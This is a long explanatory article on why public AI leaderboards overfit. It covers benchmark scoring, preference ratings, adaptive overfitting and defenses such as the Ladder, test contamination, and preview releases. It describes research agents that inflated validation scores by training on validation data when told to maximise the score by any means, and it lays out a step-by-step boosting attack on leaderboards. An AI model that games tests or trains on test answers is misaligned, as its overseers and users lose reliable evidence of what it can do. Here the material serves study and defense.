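# Why public AI leaderboards overfit, and what preview releases reveal that they miss

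## What a leaderboard score is, and what a preview release is

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Most leaderboards rank models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others rank them by the votes of people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Developers quote their positions when they announce a model, and customers check the rankings before choosing one, so developers have good reason to work on the score itself. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that it is much clearer how to do that than how to create a meaningful benchmark for the strongest models. Critics call the result overfitting, a statistical term for when a model fits the data it was tuned on better than it fits new data.

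As another check, some developers release an unfinished version of a model as a preview, collect users' complaints and fix the model before the official release. Previews may catch problems that leaderboards miss, depending on what goes into a leaderboard score.

### From tasks to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. In its example, the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. The score is evidence about reasoning only to the extent that the word problems represent it well.

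To score a model on a benchmark, a tester runs it on every task, a grader marks each attempt 1 or 0, and the tester takes the mean. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses the common name for this, pass@1, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model gets no second try after a wrong answer. Where the firm runs a task three times, it includes all three results in the mean. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the model's scores on nine benchmarks, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark with a 10% weight raises the index by one point.

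Humanity's Last Exam is an example of the exam type. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because models had scored above 90% on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions, each with a definite answer. For the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, another language model extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference answer. The top score is 54.80%, plus or minus 1.94 points. That margin is about what random variation in the choice of 2,500 questions would produce, and it doesn't cover any other kind of error.

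Coding-agent benchmarks give the model a task to carry out rather than a question to answer. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions. In Terminal-Bench, the agent uses a computer's command line for tasks such as compiling code or configuring a system. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a self-contained software environment, a set of tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution that shows one way to do it. An attempt passes only if every test passes.

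A score of this kind depends on both the model and the scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the reference scaffold that comes with the benchmark. The score also depends on the set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on version 2.1 in June 2026, but 33.8% on version 3.0, a new task set released in July, according to the Terminal-Bench team.

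Scores also depend on the marking rules, sometimes heavily. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a much larger change. When Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI, another testing firm, passed it to an older Claude model, and the pair scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, although its knowledge of science was the same. Tests can also be wrong, as has happened with SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

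### From votes to a rating

A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, now called Arena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

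No visitor compares 427 models, so Arena has to work out a ranking from pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for strength. The difference between two strengths fixes the chance that one competitor beats the other, and a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena displays the results on the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess, where the formula is:

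chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the November table with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. With a 25-point gap, the leader should win about 53.6% of its contests with the eighth-place model, since 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)) is about 0.536. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points down, the formula gives the leader only a 78% chance of winning.

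The site began with the Elo system, which adjusts ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. Most released models don't change, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update explains, so Bradley-Terry suits them better. It counts every vote equally regardless of order and treats a tie as half a win and half a loss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the method assumes a fair sample of contests. This assumption fails if a developer enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best.

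Arena also prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow. It treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. This is better than the usual practice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that the makers of only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Three gaps under one word

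Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron (the model and all its numbers are invented). Its published score is 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 short programs, each with one bug to fix.

The benchmark's makers now write 1,000 new tasks by the same method, and Heron fixes 74% of them. The six-point drop is **overfitting** in the strict sense, which means scoring higher on the test's own questions than on new questions made the same way. The drop is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. If each set had only 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Heron ran each task once, the standard error would be over seven points, too large to distinguish a six-point drop from chance.

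But the benchmark is meant to measure skill at fixing bugs, and many bugs are in large programs and have vague or mistaken descriptions. Engineers give Heron a broad sample of such bugs, with every tool working, and it fixes 55%. The drop from 74% to 55% is a gap in **validity**, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. This gap could exist even if Heron had never seen a test question in advance. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that existing terminal benchmarks have the same problem because their tasks often differ from developers' real workflows, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work.

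Then a company builds Heron into a coding product, and users keep a working fix for 40 of every 100 bugs they bring. Heron could fix another 15, but it sent the editing tool a garbled command, rewrote files that nobody had mentioned, or took so long that the user gave up. This is the **gap in use**, the difference between what a model can do and how well the product works. Few benchmarks come close to measuring it. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

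Real cases are less clear than Heron's. Nobody can observe the 55% directly, because any measurement of the ability is another test with its own faults. The 40% depends on users' decisions as well as on whether the repairs are correct. The rate in use can also be higher than the ability, if the scaffold is very good or users mostly bring easy jobs.

Only the drop from 80% to 74% is overfitting in the strict sense, though in public debate people use the word for all three gaps. The loose usage does some harm because the gaps have different remedies. If Heron's developer trained it on many short buggy programs, the 80% and 74% scores might both rise while the 55% stayed the same, and a fresh set of questions would reveal nothing wrong. Scale Labs holds back a private set of Humanity's Last Exam questions to check for overfitting in the strict sense, although it publishes no model's score on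 them. A private set cannot settle questions of validity, such as whether a model that scores well can do research on its own. Scale Labs warns that high accuracy on the exam would not by itself suggest this.

### What counts as a preview release

A preview release is a version of a model that the developer labels as unfinished and opens to users before the official release, partly to collect reports of faults. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, lists known faults in its Hy4 preview and says "we would rather ship early and hear what breaks". Google says it releases experimental models to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly and highlight its pace of innovation. It does not intend these models for production use, may replace one with another without notice, and does not promise that any will become a stable product.

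Developers give people early access to models in several other ways, which differ in who gets the model and what the developer says about its condition.

| Arrangement | Who uses the model | How the developer describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The developer's own staff | Usually not at all in public |
| Closed beta | Outsiders the developer has picked | Unfinished |
| Preview release | Any user or customer who wants it | Unfinished, and liable to change |
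| Staged rollout | A few customers, then everyone | Finished |
| Official release | Everyone the product is meant for | Finished and supported |

A staged rollout gives the product itself to some users before others, so it is easy to confuse with a preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way, first to a limited set of organisations, with plans to extend it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. An official release carries commitments that a preview lacks. When Google made Gemini 3.6 Flash generally available on 21 July 2026, it described the model as stable and ready for production. Google Cloud lists a release date for each stable model, and a retirement date once it has set one.

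Arena also lets people try models before release, but not in the way a preview does. According to Arena's *FAQ*, developers enter pre-release models in its anonymous contests under codenames, often before those models appear anywhere else. The developer can learn which answers people prefer, but voters don't know whose model they are judging and see it for only a few exchanges. Someone with a preview can run the model on their own files for a week and find failures that appear only after several days of use.

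Labelled previews also appear on leaderboards as separate entries. A sample table in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists the official Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124 and two of its previews at 1,098 and 1,075. Voters preferred the official version, but the table doesn't show whether users' fault reports contributed to its higher score.

### Baseline failures

Baseline failures are the faults that matter most for comparing previews with leaderboards. These are failures at something every use requires, such as making a well-formed tool call, following the requested format, or not inventing facts. Say a traveller asks an assistant to book the 9:15 train on 14 March. The model finds the right train but leaves the date out of its request to the booking system, so the traveller gets no ticket. Or a shop owner asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, and the model adds a 30-day refund clause that isn't in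 the contract. Neither job takes expert knowledge, but a model with a high score on Humanity's Last Exam could still make either mistake.

Leaderboards do measure some of these things. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its index on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. But it also retries failed calls to a model's servers up to 30 times and designs its answer extraction to accept valid variations in a model's output. Both choices are sensible for measuring ability, but a customer's software may need the first call to succeed and return one exact format.

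Two questions remain. The first is how far leaderboard scores diverge from what models can do, and what causes the divergence. The second is whether early deployment reveals baseline failures that leaderboards don't measure, in time for developers to fix them before the official release. Outsiders can partly answer the first by writing new test questions and rerunning the models. They have much less to work with on the second, because most of the evidence comes from the developers.

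## Reusing the same test set many times

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing its questions or answers, because the scores alone carry information about them. The developer of Heron, the invented bug-fixing model, runs a version on the 1,000 tasks, changes something, and runs the new version on the same tasks. Each score is partly skill and partly luck, since a version may happen to suit these particular tasks. If Heron can fix 74% of all such bugs, luck will typically move its score by about 1.4 points in either direction. So when a change raises the score by a point, the developer keeps it without knowing whether Heron got better. After many rounds, Heron has accumulated lucky gains that it would lose on new tasks.

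**Adaptive overfitting** arises when developers use earlier scores on a test to shape each new submission. It can happen without contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Hiding the test doesn't prevent it if developers keep getting scores back.

### How large the error can get

The error stays small if nobody looks at the scores until the end. Say a developer fixes k models in advance and scores them all on the same n questions, drawn at random from a very large pool. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for this case. The chance that at least one of the k scores misses that model's true success rate by more than ε is at most:

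2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all k models at once:

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

On a 1,000-question test, the margin of error is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 points for 10,000 models. The error is on the order of √(log k / n) for k models and n questions. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, a test can be used on a great many models before the scores become useless.

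The calculation no longer holds once the developer chooses the second model after seeing the first one's score, because the second model then depends on the test. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the worst case the error rises to the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 models to 10,000 without increasing the error takes about 1.6 times as many questions if the developer fixed the models in advance, but 100 times as many in the worst case.

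Reaching this worst case takes no skill. Blum and Hardt describe a "boosting attack" that uses random answers. In a slight variant of it, the test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the leaderboard returns the exact score of any answer sheet.

1. The attacker fills in 100 sheets by flipping a coin for every answer, and submits them all. The sheets average 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 16.
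2. The attacker reverses every answer on each sheet that scored under 500. A sheet with 488 correct answers becomes a sheet with 512. The 100 sheets now average about 512.6, or 51.3%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the answer that most of the 100 sheets give, and submits the result as a final sheet.

On each question, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5. This small advantage makes the majority correct about 60% of the time, so the final answer sheet scores about 600 out of 1,000. On new questions, the attacker is only guessing at random and scores 50%.

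The gain over 50% is roughly √(k/n) divided by π, which gives ten points here. With 400 sheets, the final score would be about 69%. The best of the 100 random sheets would score only about 54%. Combining the sheets does better because it uses all 100 scores. Only the last submission has to depend on the earlier ones.

Blum and Hardt simulated their version of the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attack inflated the public score heavily, but only about half of the final sheet's other 8,000 answers were correct. They modelled the leaderboard on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, which limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. To interfere with this attack on 4,000 questions, Kaggle would have had to round scores to roughly the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

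### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, a rule for deciding which scores to show. The organiser chooses a step size, say one point, and tracks the best score shown so far for each team. The organiser scores each new submission privately. If it beats the team's best shown score by more than one point, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the old score again, and the team learns only that it didn't improve by enough.

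With a one-point step, a team's record can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. Every other submission gets the same uninformative reply. This limits how many feedback histories a team could receive, and therefore how many models it could build in response to them. The organiser can then apply the ordinary bound to all these possible models, as if the team had fixed them in advance.

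If the step is well chosen, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the team follows. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when teams fix their models in advance. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, because the organiser never publishes the others.

The guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, the formula gives about 23 points before any constants, which is more than the ten points the coin-flipper gained on an unprotected leaderboard. But this figure barely grows as submissions increase. A million submissions would raise it to about 27 points, whereas √(k/n) would be far above 100% and therefore useless to the organiser.

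Blum and Hardt wrote a second version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new model really beats the old one. They reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo-quality competition through it and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Using the Ladder would therefore have changed little for the competitors, although that competition had little overfitting to begin with. A team can weaken the protection by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

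*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduced a method, developed by Hardt, Cynthia Dwork and others, in which researchers get scores on a hidden test set through a filter. If a model's training score and test score are close, the filter returns the training score, which the researcher could already calculate. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score plus a little random noise. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, mechanisms based on added noise can answer quadratically more queries than plain scoring can. Google presented the method as an alternative to pre-registration, in which researchers specify their whole experiment before they start.

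### What happened to heavily used tests

The worst case occurs only if someone exploits the scores about as efficiently as the coin-flipper does. Researchers in the 2010s could easily have overfit by accident, because they tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade. These were CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

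Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Across a wide range of published models, accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

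Later models lost the least accuracy, even though they had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old test. If overfitting had caused these large drops, later models should have lost the most. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an old method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point that a model had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The order of the models hardly changed.

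Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. To check how much this could matter, they built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often paid workers agreed that a photograph showed the named object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one set and 2.1 points higher for another, even though the researchers had checked all the labels by hand.

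That makes it hard to measure overfitting by writing new questions. Heron's drop from 80% to 74% counts as overfitting only if the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, and even a careful team could not ensure that for photographs. Also, if reuse had caused every model to lose the same number of points, the ImageNet comparison between old and new models would not have revealed it.

Kaggle's competitions avoid the problem of differing difficulty by splitting each test set into two parts, usually at random. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part only when it ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. A model that had adapted to the public part should do worse on the private one.

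They found very little of this. In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within two points and about as likely to favour the private part as the public one. Five competitions had larger differences, but all five had unusual data. In one, the split wasn't random. Another had a public test of 90 examples, and a third had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

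The best entries showed some signs of mild overfitting. In one popular competition, the public scores of the top 10% were about one point too high. Roelofs and colleagues also found more gaps than chance should produce, but with very large test sets even a tiny gap is statistically significant. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

### Why the damage was small

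Blum and Hardt offered one explanation before either of these studies appeared. Researchers unintentionally follow the Ladder's rule if they check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best and ignore small differences.

Mania and colleagues instead measured how similar the models are. For every pair of 66 ImageNet models, they counted how often both were right or both were wrong about the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. Because the models are this similar, a test that happens to include many images that suit one of them probably suits the others too, so testing 66 models gives far fewer than 66 separate chances of a lucky score.

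ImageNet's test set is also very large, with 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues used the standard bound to calculate that if researchers fixed the models in advance, they could score 257,397 typical models on it and be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for how similar the models are raises that number about fourfold.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed in 2019 that the number of possible answers also affects overfitting. The coin-flipper's attack works partly because a wrong answer to a two-choice question reveals the right one. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer rules out only one possibility, so each score reveals much less about the correct answers.

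Arora and Zhang (2021) proposed another explanation, based on compression, which Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) developed further in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. If an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test can rebuild a successful model from a description of a few words, then the model can have absorbed only a few words' worth of information from the test, which isn't enough to memorise the quirks of thousands of questions.

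These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of them. But they all depend on how people happened to work. A developer who reacts to every small difference, or uses software that does, loses some of the protection against overfitting.

### Several scores instead of one

Many language-model leaderboards now publish a separate score for each task or skill. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that publishing these separate scores can undo the protection the Ladder relies on.

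Suppose a leaderboard scores mathematics and coding separately. Model A scores 90 and 10, model B scores 60 and 60, and model C scores 10 and 90. Model A is best for a user who cares only about mathematics, model B for one who weights the two equally, and model C for one who cares only about coding. If the leaderboard has to serve all three users, each model sets a record, and each record reveals something about the hidden questions. With one fixed weighting, far fewer submissions would count as records.

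Allouah and Duchi worked out how many test questions a leaderboard needs if it must report the best score so far accurately, under any weighting of the criteria and against any strategy. For a fixed number of criteria, the answer grows with log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. But the cost rises exponentially as criteria are added. Once there are on the order of log k criteria, the number of questions must grow with √k, which is as bad as having to score every submission accurately. (Even √k assumes a leaderboard that protects itself with noise, like the reusable holdout. If it shows plain scores, the requirement is of the order of k.)

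They also attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. They picked two existing models and built thousands of "routers", each of which chose at random which of the two would answer each question. After submitting all the routers, they kept the ones that the feedback indicated were good, then built a final router that sent each question to the model most of the kept routers had chosen for it. This is the coin-flipping attack again, and it turns any benchmark into a two-choice test, so having many possible answers to each question offers little protection.

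Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. Under single-score feedback, the attacker sees a router's overall score only when it sets a new record. Under task-by-task feedback, the attacker sees a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all the tasks and better on one. They ran each attack 250 times and checked the results on held-back questions. A "false winner" is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones. The gap is the largest difference during an attack between the best score shown and the best score on held-back questions. In 90% of the attacks, the gap was no bigger than the figure in the table.

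| Benchmark | Gap, single score (points) | Gap, task by task (points) | False winners, single score | False winners, task by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router came first on the held-back questions in any attack. The most striking case is HELM Lite, where the attack almost never produced a false winner with a single score but almost always did with task scores. Still, these were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development has a similar effect.

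### When everyone tunes on the test

Ordinary hyperparameter tuning on the test set seems to be much less harmful. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how fast a model learns. Textbooks forbid choosing them on the test set, so a careful developer uses a separate validation set and saves the test set for the end. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) chose them both ways and compared the results.

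They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, two for image tasks and three for language tasks. They tested eight model designs on each dataset and ran each design 30 times with new random splits of the data. In every run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, then selected one by its validation score and one by its test score.

Choosing on the test set always raised the average score, but not by much. The gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, and between 1.3 and 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with far fewer examples. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

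The rankings barely changed when every design was tuned on the test set. They stayed the same on three of the five datasets, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places over a difference too small to be meaningful. But when only one design at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. The inflation in scores therefore matters most when some developers tune on the test set more than others, and a leaderboard's readers usually can't tell how much tuning each developer has done.

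This experiment is a mild test of adaptive overfitting because random search chooses all 30 settings without using earlier scores. This is close to fixing the models in advance, where theory also predicts a small error. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a method that uses each result to choose the next setting could produce larger gaps.

### Automated researchers

An AI agent can train a model, read its test score, change the code and try again hundreds of times without getting tired. Experiments with agents are therefore a better test of whether people avoided overfitting only because they worked slowly.

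Bertran and colleagues gave this job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents worked on eight datasets, including image recognition, census data and language modelling. They could ask for validation scores but couldn't see the validation examples, and the researchers kept another set of examples entirely hidden. After up to several hundred attempts per task, the validation scores still closely matched the scores on the hidden examples.

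The researchers then tested the compression explanation. Whenever an agent set a new record, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent received only this summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. One language model involved about 30 non-standard choices, yet a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance. When the summary was cut to eight tokens, performance dropped sharply.

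In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten their previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, they did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full numerical scores. This feedback let the researchers calculate guaranteed margins for the five classification tasks. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the margins were between about 0.6 and 2.5 points, and all the observed gaps fell within them.

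Bertran and colleagues got the agents to overfit only after giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. The compression test flagged all 38, because fresh agents working from 128-token summaries couldn't reproduce any of these results. It also wrongly flagged six of the other 64 checkpoints. However, the agents often got their inflated scores by training directly on the validation examples, which is contamination and doesn't show that seeing only the scores would have led them to overfit.

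*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, supports the same conclusion. Earlier research agents had scored worse on MLE-bench, a set of former Kaggle competitions, when they ran for longer, and their developers blamed overfitting. The Meta researchers suspected the scoring. The agents had been checking their own work on data splits that changed between attempts, so a lucky split or a bug in the checking code could make a poor solution look excellent. When the researchers reproduced this setup on 30 competitions, their agent's average percentile among the competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. When they scored every attempt on the same hidden examples, the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours.

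The agent was still choosing its next steps by repeatedly scoring itself on one fixed set of examples. If it had been overfitting to them, picking the final entry by that score should have worked less well over time. That method kept working, and picking by the score on a separate, unused set made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

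One result on a smaller benchmark is less reassuring. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) studies programs that automatically improve an agent's instructions and software by testing changes on a fixed set of Terminal-Bench tasks. One of these programs, GEPA, made strong gains on those tasks, but its changes helped little or even hurt when new tasks arrived. New tasks can also need different skills, so this drop is not a clean measure of overfitting. But it is what one would expect when a program can try many changes and has few tasks to test them on.

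### When reuse alone is a serious problem

In ordinary development, reusing a test with thousands of questions probably adds about a point to the best scores. The ImageNet, Kaggle and tuning studies all support this estimate, though mostly for models much simpler than today's. Results from the agents that trained new models in 2026 support it too. If a current language model scores ten points lower on an equally hard set of new questions, repeated scoring alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

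Small tests are the main exception. If a developer fixes 20 versions of a model in advance and runs each once, the formula for fixed models gives a margin covering all 20 of 1.8 points on 10,000 questions, 3.7 points on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 22.5 points on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. These are upper limits, and most errors would be much smaller. But even before the developer adapts to the scores, the limit on the smallest test is wider than the differences people usually want to measure.

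Reuse is also dangerous when a program can make thousands of submissions and see detailed scores for each, or when one developer tunes on the test far more than its rivals do. Organizers can reduce the risk by limiting submissions or, like the Ladder, showing only clear improvements, but only if they keep the answers secret. Many benchmarks publish their questions and answers, so a developer can privately score as many versions of its model as it likes, or raise its score much faster by training the model on the test itself.

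## Test questions in the training data, and training for the test

Developers can train a model on a test unintentionally, because language models learn from vast amounts of web text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions, and people disagree about whether that is gaming the test or ordinary teaching.

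### Four ways to be ready for one question

Suppose a school mathematics benchmark contains this question: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 22.

In the simplest case, the training data contain the question and its answer word for word, and the model memorizes "22". That wouldn't help it with a new question about a candlemaker, so this is overfitting in the strict sense.

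A reworded copy is harder to classify. The training data might contain a question about a florist who fills 6 buckets with 12 tulips each and sells 50, or the baker's question in French. If the model has only memorized that 6, 12 and 50 go with 22, it has overfitted, but if it learned from the florist question to multiply and then subtract, it will do better on new questions too.

A model with a web browser can also look up the solution during the test. This is overfitting in the strict sense, because the method fails on new questions whose solutions nobody has posted. It isn't contamination, since the answer was never in the training data. Searching those data therefore won't reveal it, and a tester has to read the log of the model's searches or rerun the test with the web switched off. The log may not show whether the model copied a solution or only read background material. Switching off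 the web also removes a tool that the model may need for legitimate work, so a lower score doesn't prove copying.

The last case is training for the test. The developer trains the model on 100,000 short word problems that don't include the baker problem. All have whole-number answers in the format required for grading. The model gets better at both the baker problem and the candlemaker problem, so this isn't overfitting in the strict sense. Critics say the score is less valid because part of it now reflects familiarity with one kind of exercise. Defenders reply that people also learn mathematics by doing exercises.

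### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test's questions. Developers usually look for shared strings of text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for matching runs of 13 words, and its filter for GPT-4 for matching runs of 50 characters. Such filters would catch a question copied word for word but could miss one that had been reworded.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters miss. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched for passages close in meaning to test questions in 1% of the data from its first training stage and all the data from later stages. They then used a language model to check whether each passage stated the same task or supplied the idea needed to solve it.

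Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, had at least one such match, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces matches. All the filters together would have removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

Many of these matches probably came from people who had never seen the benchmark, so the figures don't mean that the test leaked. One MBPP task, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time. But the search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers report scores. The developers have since fixed the error.

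Some developers now check their training data for overlap with test questions in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar content. Outsiders can't run these checks on most models because the developers keep the training data private.

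### Getting a model to recite the test

A tester who can't see the training data can give the model the opening of a question and check whether it completes the rest. If the model continues "A baker fills 6 trays" with the same 12 rolls and 50 sales as the original, it has probably seen the question. But the model may also guess the rest of a predictable question from its opening.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November study from GAIR and Xinxu AI, avoids this problem by giving the model no part of the question it might recite. The researchers tested four base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Tencent's Hy3 preview. A base model has been through the first and largest stage of training but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, so it simply continues whatever text it receives. For each of 20 benchmarks, the procedure was:

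1. Show the model a few solved examples, followed by one test question.
2. Turn off the usual stopping rules, so that the model answers and then keeps writing until it reaches a length limit.
3. Compare everything it writes with the other questions in the test set.

A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any options or context and the stored answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases.

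After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including their stored solutions and the original misspelling "examble". After answering a question from OpenBookQA, a school science quiz, it wrote 15 more, and 14 of them matched the test completely.

The researchers then ran each benchmark normally and calculated an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong. The table gives the share of questions leaked on the four benchmarks where ERNIE leaked most, and the average scores over all 20 benchmarks.

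| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Average with no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3 preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

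ERNIE fell from first place to last, and the Hy3 preview rose from third to first. About half a point of every model's drop in score comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, so the researchers don't treat those matches as leakage, although they still deduct them from the averages.

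The recitations are very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on these tests. But the Anti-Hack score is a poor estimate of ERNIE's ability, because it treats every leaked question as one the model would have got wrong. ERNIE scored 59% on GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, getting about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. DeepSeek and MiMo scored 51% on the whole benchmark, so leakage probably added about nine points to ERNIE's score. On GSM8K, ERNIE did only about six points better on the leaked questions than on the rest.

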